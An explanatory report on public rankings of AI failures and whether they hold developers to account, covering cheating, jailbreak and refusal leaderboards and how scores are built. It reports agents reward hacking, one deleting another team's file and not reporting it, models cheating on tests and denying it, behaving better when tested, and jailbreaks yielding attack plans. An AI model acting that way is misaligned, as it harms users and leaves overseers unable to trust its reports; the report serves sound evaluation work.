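# Public rankings of AI model failures, and whether they hold developers to account

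## What a ranking of AI failures is and what accountability requires

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a ranking of 20 AI models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of test runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the two worst results in the ranking.

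A failure ranking is a public list that orders AI models, or the companies that develop them, by how often or how badly they fail a set of tests. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Developers usually offer several models at once, and results can differ widely within one company. For example, Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in 8.0% of runs on the test where Gemini 3.8 Flash came last. So "Google came last" means that one Google model came last on one test.

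Most rankings of AI failures count how often models fail, but some measure how hard it is to make them fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes the second approach. It ranks four models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

A company report card differs from a ranking of model failures, although headline writers tend to confuse the two. It ranks developers by their policies, disclosures and practices, with test results as at most one part. The best-known example is probably the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A company can do well on one kind of list and badly on the other without either list being wrong. For example, it might publish a careful safety policy and still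 sell a model that cheats.

### The terms behind the scores

A tester sends an AI model hundreds or thousands of prepared requests and marks each result as a pass or a fail under the test's criteria. The failure rate is the share of results marked as fails.

A model's failure rate depends heavily on what the test counts as wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, counts it as cheating when a model takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on the institute's cybersecurity tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Gray Swan uses everyday tasks and its own list of what counts as cheating, so its percentages aren't comparable with the institute's.

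This cheating is called reward hacking, which means meeting the measured goal of a task without doing the task itself. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a job on a computer by themselves instead of only replying to messages. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which the tester asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. The agent met the narrow goal of freeing space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

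Other tests measure which requests a model will help with. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so here a high number is good. But a model that declined every request would get a perfect score and be useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a stalled process, and the chatbot replies with a warning about violence. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for both problems with a composite score, a single number that weights and combines several test results. The company averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight because the harms in question are so serious.

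When testers have thousands of answers to mark, they often use a judge model, an AI model that marks another model's answers as pass or fail. Because any test samples only some of what a model might do, a careful publisher gives a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the measured score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating test, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that scored 6% might well be no worse than Opus 5.5, but one that scored 62.8% is almost certainly worse, at least on these tasks.

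A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful output. It can be inside the model, such as training it to refuse, or around it, such as a filter that screens messages on their way to the user. The difference matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the filter. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without such filters and tests closed models through their developers' own services, reasoning that a motivated attacker would approach them this way.

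The last term is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves better under test than in use, its measured failure rate will understate how often it fails in use.

### Who publishes rankings, and who pays

Evaluation companies such as Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis earn their income by measuring AI. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes. It keeps editorial control of the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a report by the technology news site TechCrunch. A free ranking presumably advertises the paid service, which gives the company a reason to look strict as well as a reason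 not to offend customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason is stronger. It is slightly reassuring that an Nvidia model came last on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis says it wants to help users and decision-makers choose models. It launched its safety index with a list of risk types that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations, including Gray Swan. The index starts with the harms that these partners said concerned them most. For now, it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. That is a defensible place to begin, but Nvidia, Microsoft and several of the other partners build models, so companies with an interest in the results had a say in what counts as a failure.

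Nonprofits such as FAR.AI depend largely on grants and donations, and a dramatic result helps them influence the debate and make a case for further funding. Campaign groups have the same incentive more openly, since they publish to change what companies and governments do. University researchers work mostly on research grants and gain publications and citations, which come more readily from a new test than from rerunning an old one. News organisations pay for tests themselves and gain a story. Some are also in dispute with AI developers over the use of their articles, which a reader may want to know when a newsroom reports that chatbots garble the news.

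Governments fund testing from taxes and gain evidence for their own decisions. They differ on whether to name the models. The AI Security Institute used named publication, which identifies the model behind each result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, chose anonymised publication, which replaces model names with labels. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) recounts how GAO staff, in covert tests in spring 2026, got each of the four to produce a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO's public summary calls them Platforms A to D and does not match the letters to names.

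The GAO results would not be a ranking even if they named the platforms. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, so the four did not all get the same test. A ranking requires testing every model under identical conditions, which also makes rankings costly to produce.

Doubts about independence also apply to outside evaluators who don't publish rankings. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about how independent the field is and how mature its science is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. A publisher that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks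 might struggle to meet the second condition if much of its income comes from any one of them.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, for openness or good conduct in general, but the narrower definition is more useful because one can check whether it is met.

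Accountability for AI requires that the developer explain its conduct, that someone be able to judge the explanation, and that consequences be possible. The accountable party is the developer rather than the model, because only the developer decided to release the model and can be fined for it.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds this structure in Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave 25 elected barons authority over the king's observance of the charter. Any four could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the barons had armed force behind them if he refused. A more recent framework for applications built on language models, *LAAF* (2026), lists five elements (an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining, and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any one is missing. Standards matter here because a rank shows which models did worse than others,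 but not how much failure is too much, so even the best model on a list might be unacceptable, or the worst acceptable.

By itself, publishing a ranking only supplies material for the second requirement, judgement. That material is valuable because the forum is otherwise short of information. Kun points out that the party under scrutiny knows far more than the forum does, and that the forum can often get details only if that party cooperates. Outside tests get around part of this problem, because anyone with access to a model can run them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts establishing the facts, which a ranking helps to do, as one part of accountability, alongside assigning responsibility, applying standards and having the capacity to impose sanctions.

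A public ranking of AI failures does not oblige anyone to explain them. TechCrunch asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceXAI (the current name of Grok's developer) and Thinking Machines Lab for comment on Gray Swan's results, and InternetUA's version of the report contains no reply from any of them. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition for accountability but not a form of it, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinizing it.

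A reasonable objection to this is that bad publicity hurts, so a low rank may already be a consequence. Bovens allows informal consequences, including damage to a public image, and accepts that the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office can expose waste that only parliament has the power to stop, and the publisher of a ranking could play a similar role. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes reputational risk as often a key motive for safety work where regulation is unsettled. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, but still includes groups that audit developers and publicise the results among the possible forums.

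The objection shows that a ranking can help to bring about consequences, but not that it meets the first requirement, which is that developers explain themselves. The officials in Bovens' examples had to appear and answer questions, whereas a developer can ignore a bad headline and release its next model without explaining anything. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a developer's reputation will suffer. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that anyone impose them, but somebody must still have the power to do so.

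Kun illustrates that power with examples from other industries. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to compatibility testing because nobody would buy a hotspot that worked with only some devices, and carmakers accept inspections because the law requires them. Kun judged in 2025 that neither market nor legal pressure was yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

Developers can also impose an obligation on themselves, and Bovens counts voluntary audits as an example. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish its risk assessments. This arrangement can bring out explanations that outside tests could not, such as why the company judged a risk acceptable. Its weakness is that Anthropic chose the evaluators and wrote the terms.

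### Routes from a low rank to a safer model

Kun puts one more step after the sanction, a change to the AI itself, because the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future. A published rank could lead to such a change by six routes:

- Managers may fix a failure to protect the company's reputation.
- Customers can move to a model with a better place on the list, or make a fix a condition of buying.
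- Staff who dislike working for the company in last place can press for safety work from inside, or leave.
- Rival developers can advertise their better results and draw the others into competing on safety, the "race to the top" that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes for.
- People whom a model has harmed can sue, and can offer the published result to a court as evidence that the developer knew of the fault.
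- Regulators can open an investigation, demand documents, impose a fine or keep a product off the market.

Only courts and regulators can normally force a developer to explain itself. Pressure from the public, customers, staff or rivals might make a model safer without the developer explaining anything, so a better score the following year is good for users but is not by itself a sign of accountability.

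## How test results become a score and a rank

Each of these routes starts from a model's place on a list. To make the list, a publisher chooses the harms, writes the requests, runs the models, marks the answers, combines the marks and sorts the results. Two sensible publishers could choose differently at any of these steps and end up with different models in last place.

Artificial Analysis's safety index, launched on December 1, 2026, with results for 56 models, involves nearly all of these choices. It combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks to get around a refusal.

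### Choosing the harms

The list of risks behind the index has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias. The index itself covers only a small part of this list. Of the examples that Artificial Analysis gives, the first version tests for help with hacking, self-harm, harm to children, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It leaves leaks of personal data, deception, flattery of the user and sexual images made without consent for later, so these do not yet affect a model's score.

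Publishers differ in which failures they test for. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The research behind EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* concerns political bias, the falsification of history and support for limits on human rights. A model could therefore rank first on one list and low on the other without either list being wrong.

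The choice of harms to test affects the scores. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The choice can also change the ranking when models have different weak points, but a harm that every model handles equally badly lowers all the scores together. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 models on 57 sets of test questions. The top model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most of them but struggled on one about extracting prompts. A different model might have come first if the ranking had given that subject more weight.

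The day the index came out, its partner NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, a new family of its open models, and a Model Risk Bench that Microsoft had contributed to. This is a reason to look closely at what the partners decide to add next, though it isn't evidence that either company steered the choice of harms.

### Writing the requests

Once a publisher has chosen a topic, such as cyberattacks, it needs requests to test models with. It can have experts write them. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the basis of FORTRESS-AA, used 500 expert-written requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. A publisher can also take requests from real conversations. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the evaluation company Arena did this for a ranking of agents that it published on December 3, 2026. Arena went through 180,000 conversations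 between users and AI models and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy.

Requests from real users are more realistic, but they over-represent whatever people ask on one website, and few of those people are likely to be able to build a bomb. Experts can write rare, dangerous requests, but they have to guess how an attacker would phrase them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, acknowledges a similar weakness in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The benchmark's requests are artificial, and each is a single message, so a model that gives in only at the tenth message of a conversation would look safe.

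The way a request is presented also affects how hard it is for a model to refuse. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests. Its original developers applied 16 attack methods to each one, whereas a later version from Stanford puts the requests to the model directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. The lab marks the test as saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that it barely separates them. Direct requests mostly show which models fail to refuse even a plain request, while attacks show which models' refusals are fragile, so there is no reason to expect the two methods to produce the same list.

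Harmless requests need as much care as harmful ones, because they expose over-refusal. They should closely resemble the harmful requests. If they were too easy, such as a request for a soup recipe, every model would answer them all, and over-refusal would have no effect on the ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word will fail on the harmless prompts, while one that ignores such words will fail on the unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis similarly uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm.

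### Running the models

The publisher must then decide what counts as the model. Under Artificial Analysis's rules, a closed model's score can include the effect of an outside filter, while an open-weight model's cannot. This suits a test of what an attacker could get, but a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter may have a much safer system than the score suggests. Artificial Analysis also charts open-weight models separately. MLCommons goes further and lists bare models apart from systems with added moderation, such as a version of Mistral Large with an output filter.

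Models can answer the same request differently each time, so one run per request leaves a lot to luck. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true one. For n independent runs and a failure rate p, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points with 125 independent runs and 6 points with 25. The gap between two models has a larger standard error, about 3.8 points with 125 independent runs each, because chance affects both results. By the usual 95% standard, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance.

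The standard error depends on how independent the runs are. Suppose a publisher runs each of 25 scenarios five times, for a total of 125 runs. If the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 6 points, the same as for 25 runs. If the scenario made no difference to how likely the model was to fail, all 125 runs would count, and the standard error would be 2.7 points. In practice, some scenarios produce more failures than others, but the model's behavior still varies within each one, so the standard error falls between these two figures. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. If r is 0.5, the 125 runs are worth about 42 independent ones, and the standard error is about 4.6 points.

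Arena's results give some idea of how large that correlation can be. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, and the worst of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of compliance for every request, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once in five tries, but only 68.3% did. So the model must have refused some requests nearly every time and accepted others nearly every time. A rough calculation from the two figures puts r at about 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the assumed mix of easy and hard requests.

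Each score in Gray Swan's cheating ranking is a mean over 25 scenarios. Repeating those scenarios more times would measure more precisely how a model behaves in them, but readers want to know how it behaves on everyday tasks in general, and that would take more scenarios. Arena's scores are more reliable because they draw on 735 requests. Its best model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, and the runner-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, in 8.4%. Even if the five repeats of each request give no more information than a single run, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

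When tests are repeated, a ranking must also choose which rate to report. Arena's models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but an average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. Models can rank differently on the two measures. For example, one model might always comply with the same 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each try. The second complies half as often per run, but over five tries it complies at least once with about 41% of requests, compared with 20% for the first. The five-try figure seems the better guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker can ask again. The rate per run is more relevant for an agent that might do damage by accident while working for an honest user.

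### Marking the answers

Someone now has to decide which answers are failures. This is easy when a model writes "I can't help with that" and stops, but many answers are less clear. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model refused only after it had already taken an action. A marker who reads only the final message would pass these cases. Other answers begin with a warning and then help anyway, or help with half of the request. The original marking scheme for XSTest had four levels to deal with such cases, and a publisher who wants a simple failure rate has to decide which levels count as failures.

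Arena ran 735 requests five times on each of 15 models. Because this produced 55,125 answers, it used AI models rather than people to mark them. Li and colleagues list some known weaknesses of such judge models, whose verdicts can change with the wording of their instructions or the order of the answers, and can differ from one run to the next. One remedy is to leave the judge less to decide. Knight and colleagues wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of their 500 requests, so that the judge checks for particular pieces of dangerous content instead of forming a general impression.

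Even a judge that is right about 97% of the time can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are bad and the judge catches 90% of them, or 1.8% of all answers. It also wrongly flags 3% of the good answers, which adds another 2.9% because good answers make up 98% of the total. The published failure rate is then about 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and most of the flagged answers were fine.

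If the judge makes these errors at the same rates for every model, the ranking stays the same. A model with 6% bad answers would get a published rate of about 8.2%, which is less than twice the other model's 4.7%, even though its true rate is three times as high. But the judge may well treat models differently, for example because one of them phrases its refusals in an unusual way. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of a rival's good answers, a rival with 3% bad answers would get a published rate of about 3.7% and rank ahead of the safer model at 4.7%.

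The publisher can correct for this fairly cheaply by having people mark a sample of the answers and using their verdicts to estimate how often the judge misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. In the first example, it would subtract the 3% false alarm rate from the published 4.7% and divide by 0.87 (the 90% catch rate minus the 3%), which gives back 2%. The sample has to include enough answers from each model, or the correction will miss the differences between models that disturb the order.

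### Combining the marks

At this point a model has several scores, which must be combined into one to rank it. Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones, and the size of that difference can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. An ordinary arithmetic mean gives the following composite scores.

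| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 92.5 | B |
| 67% | 88.7 | 91.7 | B |
| 75% | 91.0 | 91.3 | B |
| 80% | 92.4 | 91.0 | A |
| 90% | 95.2 | 90.5 | A |

A scores 8 points higher than the other model on refusals but 25 points lower on harmless requests, so it leads only if refusals carry more than 25/33, or about 76%, of the total weight. Weights of 67% and 80% both fit the description "refusals count for more", but they put different models first.

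Neither model is better for every use. A lets through 2 harmful requests in 100 where B lets through 10, which might matter a great deal if the requests are about nerve agents. But A also turns away 30 harmless questions in 100, and a chemistry teacher would soon stop using it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that improving one measure of responsible AI can worsen another, and that there is no framework for such trade-offs. A publisher therefore has no standard way to weight the two scores. The best it can do is show both next to the composite and let readers apply their own weights.

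Rankings depend on the formula as well as the weights. Li and colleagues compare three ways to combine a safety score with a score for general ability. A simple average counts a point on either score equally. A root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared scores) favours models with uneven scores, because squaring gives more weight to the higher score. The third formula, which they chose, measures how far a model is from a perfect result on both, which penalises a serious weakness. For example, a model that scores 99 and 60 beats one that scores 78 on both under the simple average, by 79.5 to 78, but loses under the third formula, by about 72 to 78.

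Giving tests equal weight doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking, because a test has more effect when models' scores on it differ more. EuroSafeAI weights its dimensions equally, and the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* is a plain average of six tests of dangerous behaviour. If models differ by up to 60 points on one of six tests and by up to 5 points on each of the others, then after averaging, the first test can separate two models by 10 points and the other five together by only about 4, so the first test largely determines the ranking. Easy tests have little influence. About a third of the tasks in *Libra-Leaderboard* had average scores above 90%, which left little room for them to affect a model's rank.

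An average can also hide how serious the failures are. Gray Swan's mean over 25 scenarios counts each scenario equally, whether the cheating in it would make a user lose an hour's work or a month's. Some publishers use human judgement at this stage. For example, an independent review panel grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Readers then have to trust the panel's judgement instead of a calculation.

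### Sorting the list

Ranking models by score still involves a few choices, such as which models to include. MLCommons names three that met its criteria but do not appear in its results, because their developers either prohibit such testing or asked to be left out: a preview version of xAI's Grok 3, a Hunyuan model from Tencent and a Nemotron model from Nvidia. An omitted model might have scored lower than the one ranked last, so a developer may end up at the bottom only because it was more willing to be tested. Naming the omitted models, as MLCommons does, is a good partial remedy. Arena's first agent ranking includes no closed models, so it can't show whether MiniMax's model is worse than ChatGPT or Claude. Arena plans to test closed models next.

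Publishers must also choose how to rank models with equal or nearly equal scores. Four models in EuroSafeAI's list have the same score of 71 but occupy ranks 9 to 12, so a journalist could report that one is three places behind another when the difference means nothing. Publishers could avoid this by giving a shared rank to models whose scores are too close to separate, or by printing a range of plausible ranks for each model. Readers can make a rough check themselves by looking at the scores before the ranks.

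Finally, publishers revise their methods, so a model can lose places between one version of a ranking and the next without having changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version of another of its rankings, the Decision Index, in November 2026. It cut the weight of one test from 25% to 10%, removed another because too many models were close to the maximum score, and changed how it scores each answer. The top three models are now within a point of each other. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, including making the index harder to game, and a ranking would soon become useless if its publisher never updated the tests.

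## Four views on publishing rankings of AI failures

People who know how much a rank depends on the publisher's choices still disagree about whether to publish one. Some want every result published with the model's name. A second group thinks rankings mislead the people they should help, and a third thinks a list of weak models also helps criminals. A fourth doubts that publicity achieves much unless the law gives outsiders access and makes somebody act on what they find. The views overlap. FAR.AI, for example, names the models in its ranking but keeps much of the detail of its attacks private.

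### Publish the results and name the models

InternetUA's explanation of Gray Swan's tracker notes that most public safety data about AI models comes from the developers' own tests. Developers usually compare a new model with their previous one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI objects that this comparison shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. For example, a model could be twice as hard to break as its predecessor and still be easier to break than every competing model.

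FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models to look for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the ranking, describes tests of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an expert put together. Of the expert's jailbreaks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The report estimates that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for each of the other two models, if one exists at all.

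A gap like this also weakens developers' common excuse that nobody knows how to fix a fault, because a rival has already fixed it. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against in their products.

That is good evidence that a fix is possible, but not that it is quick or without drawbacks. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A test of harmful requests can't measure how many harmless questions the better-defended models also refuse.

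FAR.AI based a pass mark on the same argument. A model meets its Minimal Standard for Safeguards if no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a set of common types can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The bar is deliberately low, and attacks that other companies already stop can break a model that fails. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out some stronger methods, such as attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

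The weakest model matters more here than the best one, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. On FAR.AI's figures, an attacker who can choose among the four models pays $58, the price for the weakest, Grok. If only Grok's developer fixed its model, the price would rise to $278. If Google fixed Gemini as well, it would pass $14,000. Until both were fixed, further improvements to Claude or GPT would make no difference. The race to the top that Gray Swan's co-founder hopes for would therefore do little against this kind of misuse unless the companies with the weakest models joined in. The real minimum may be below $58, since the ranking leaves out many models. Timm and colleagues used one of these, a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write their marking criteria.

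The standard also draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable failure, which a rank does not. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it in international talks. For now, it is one nonprofit's standard. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

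The Future of Life Institute makes a similar case about companies' conduct, and argues for outside checks instead of companies vouching for themselves. In July 2026, its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The panel graded against absolute standards, which avoids a weakness of plain rankings, where first place can look like a pass. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute keeps most indicators the same between editions so that readers can follow a company over time.

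Naming companies lets a critic make a specific demand of whoever can meet it. For example, the institute tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to settle who has the authority to stop a release. Both companies could easily ignore a general complaint about the industry. The institute also marks companies on whether they answer its questions. Five of the nine returned its survey, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The marking doesn't oblige companies to explain themselves, but it gives them a small incentive to respond.

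Gray Swan promises to publish every result. This is useful because the company also sells evaluations to developers, and readers would otherwise have to wonder which results a customer had asked it to drop. Gray Swan also keeps a public log of changes and invites people to report errors, so a developer can report a score it thinks is wrong.

### Rankings mislead their readers

One can oppose rankings without wanting to keep the results secret. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues argue that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if its publisher reports it selectively or unclearly. They read 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside testers, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it explained its context. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for who had selected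 and paid them. On that last point, 17 of the 20 reports gave no information.

These scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so they don't show that any results were wrong. Some of the reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, so readers can guess who paid for them. But if full reports leave out this much information, a headline about who came last is unlikely to include it. Staufer and colleagues propose that each evaluation come with a standard "audit card" setting out who did it, what access they had and what the result can't show.

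A reader who sees only one ranking may also choose the wrong model. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, but Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A company that wants an agent to read emails from strangers should probably care more about the second test. Scale Labs shows part of this trade-off on its leaderboard for the FORTRESS test by printing each model's over-refusal score in brackets after its risk score. But it ranks the models by risk alone, so an overcautious model can come first.

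The critics' second complaint is that a ranking rewards training to the test. A developer can train its model on a test's published questions, or on thousands of similar ones, until the model refuses anything that looks like the test. Its score then improves even if it is no safer in ordinary use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Publishing the results as a ranking worsens this problem by raising the reward for a good score.

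Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Scale Labs adds private prompts to the public ones. This helps, but it means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer receives each question when the tester asks it.

FAR.AI's test looks harder to game. Its toolkit can combine jailbreak techniques in more than 100 million ways, so training a model to resist only a few attacks would gain its developer little. Training to the test does the most damage when the test covers only a small part of the danger, but a developer that trained its model to resist all these combinations would largely have fixed the fault the test measures.

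The third complaint is that companies can publicize a good result while other objections to them go unanswered. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a face recognition company that used a method of the American Civil Liberties Union to claim 100% accuracy across all demographic groups. The claim did not address the main legal objection to Clearview, which was about how it had collected people's faces. An AI developer could likewise publicize first place in a cheating test, and it would not have to repeat the publisher's caveats.

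Some developers avoid being ranked, as MLCommons' list of missing models shows. They may have good reasons, such as a test that doesn't suit the product, but readers can't tell from a model's absence whether the reason was good.

The best reply to the critics is that without rankings, people would rely on developers' own claims, which have most of the same faults and come from companies with more to gain. Much of the criticism therefore supports publishing results differently rather than withholding them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of 12 companies by the nonprofit SaferAI, gives the reasoning and suggested improvements for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disputes its place can find the exact judgement it disagrees with.

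### Tell developers and governments first

By long-standing custom, a security researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows it time to write a fix (often 90 days), and then publishes. The delay protects users, who can do little about a flaw until there is a fix, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report.

Applied to AI, this custom counts against publishing a ranking of safeguards as soon as the results are ready. FAR.AI itself expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try several others. The outcome then depends on whether they find a weak model before they give up or security staff notice them. A public ranking, even without instructions for an attack, lets them go straight to the weak model. They make fewer failed attempts, so security staff have fewer chances to catch them.

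How much a ranking helps attackers depends on how determined they are. A determined attacker gains little, because trying four chatbots is easy, and FAR.AI says that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks take about fifteen minutes to find online. An impulsive attacker gains more, since they would be the most likely to give up after a few refusals. Buyers and officials could also use the ranking, but they would never run hundreds of thousands of prompts to work it out themselves. Attackers can learn roughly the same thing by trial and error, so keeping the ranking secret mostly withholds it from everyone else. This seems to favour publishing the order of the models, but not the attacks that worked.

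The risk of publishing also depends on the kind of failure. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a model deletes other people's files to finish a task, but a list of the agents that most readily obey hidden instructions would be quite useful to a thief. Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a waiting period gives little protection.

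Governments have both published and withheld findings about AI. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI but is not releasing it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. The US Government Accountability Office hid which chatbot had produced which attack plan. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, disclosed that all five of the advanced models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most of them would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The British and American choices may be more consistent than they look, because a would-be bomber could use the American results but not the British ones.

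As a compromise, FAR.AI published a report that names the models and gives their scores but leaves out details that might help an attacker. Before publication, it sent the companies an unredacted report so that they could correct errors and improve their security. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

American accounting has a stricter form of private reporting. The board that inspects audit firms does not publish a defect if the firm fixes it within 12 months, as Raji and colleagues describe. This gives the firm a strong reason to act, but a year is too long for AI. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, and by mid-November Gray Swan had results for several Gemini 4 models. Under a 12-month rule, a developer could replace a faulty model without its users ever hearing about the fault.

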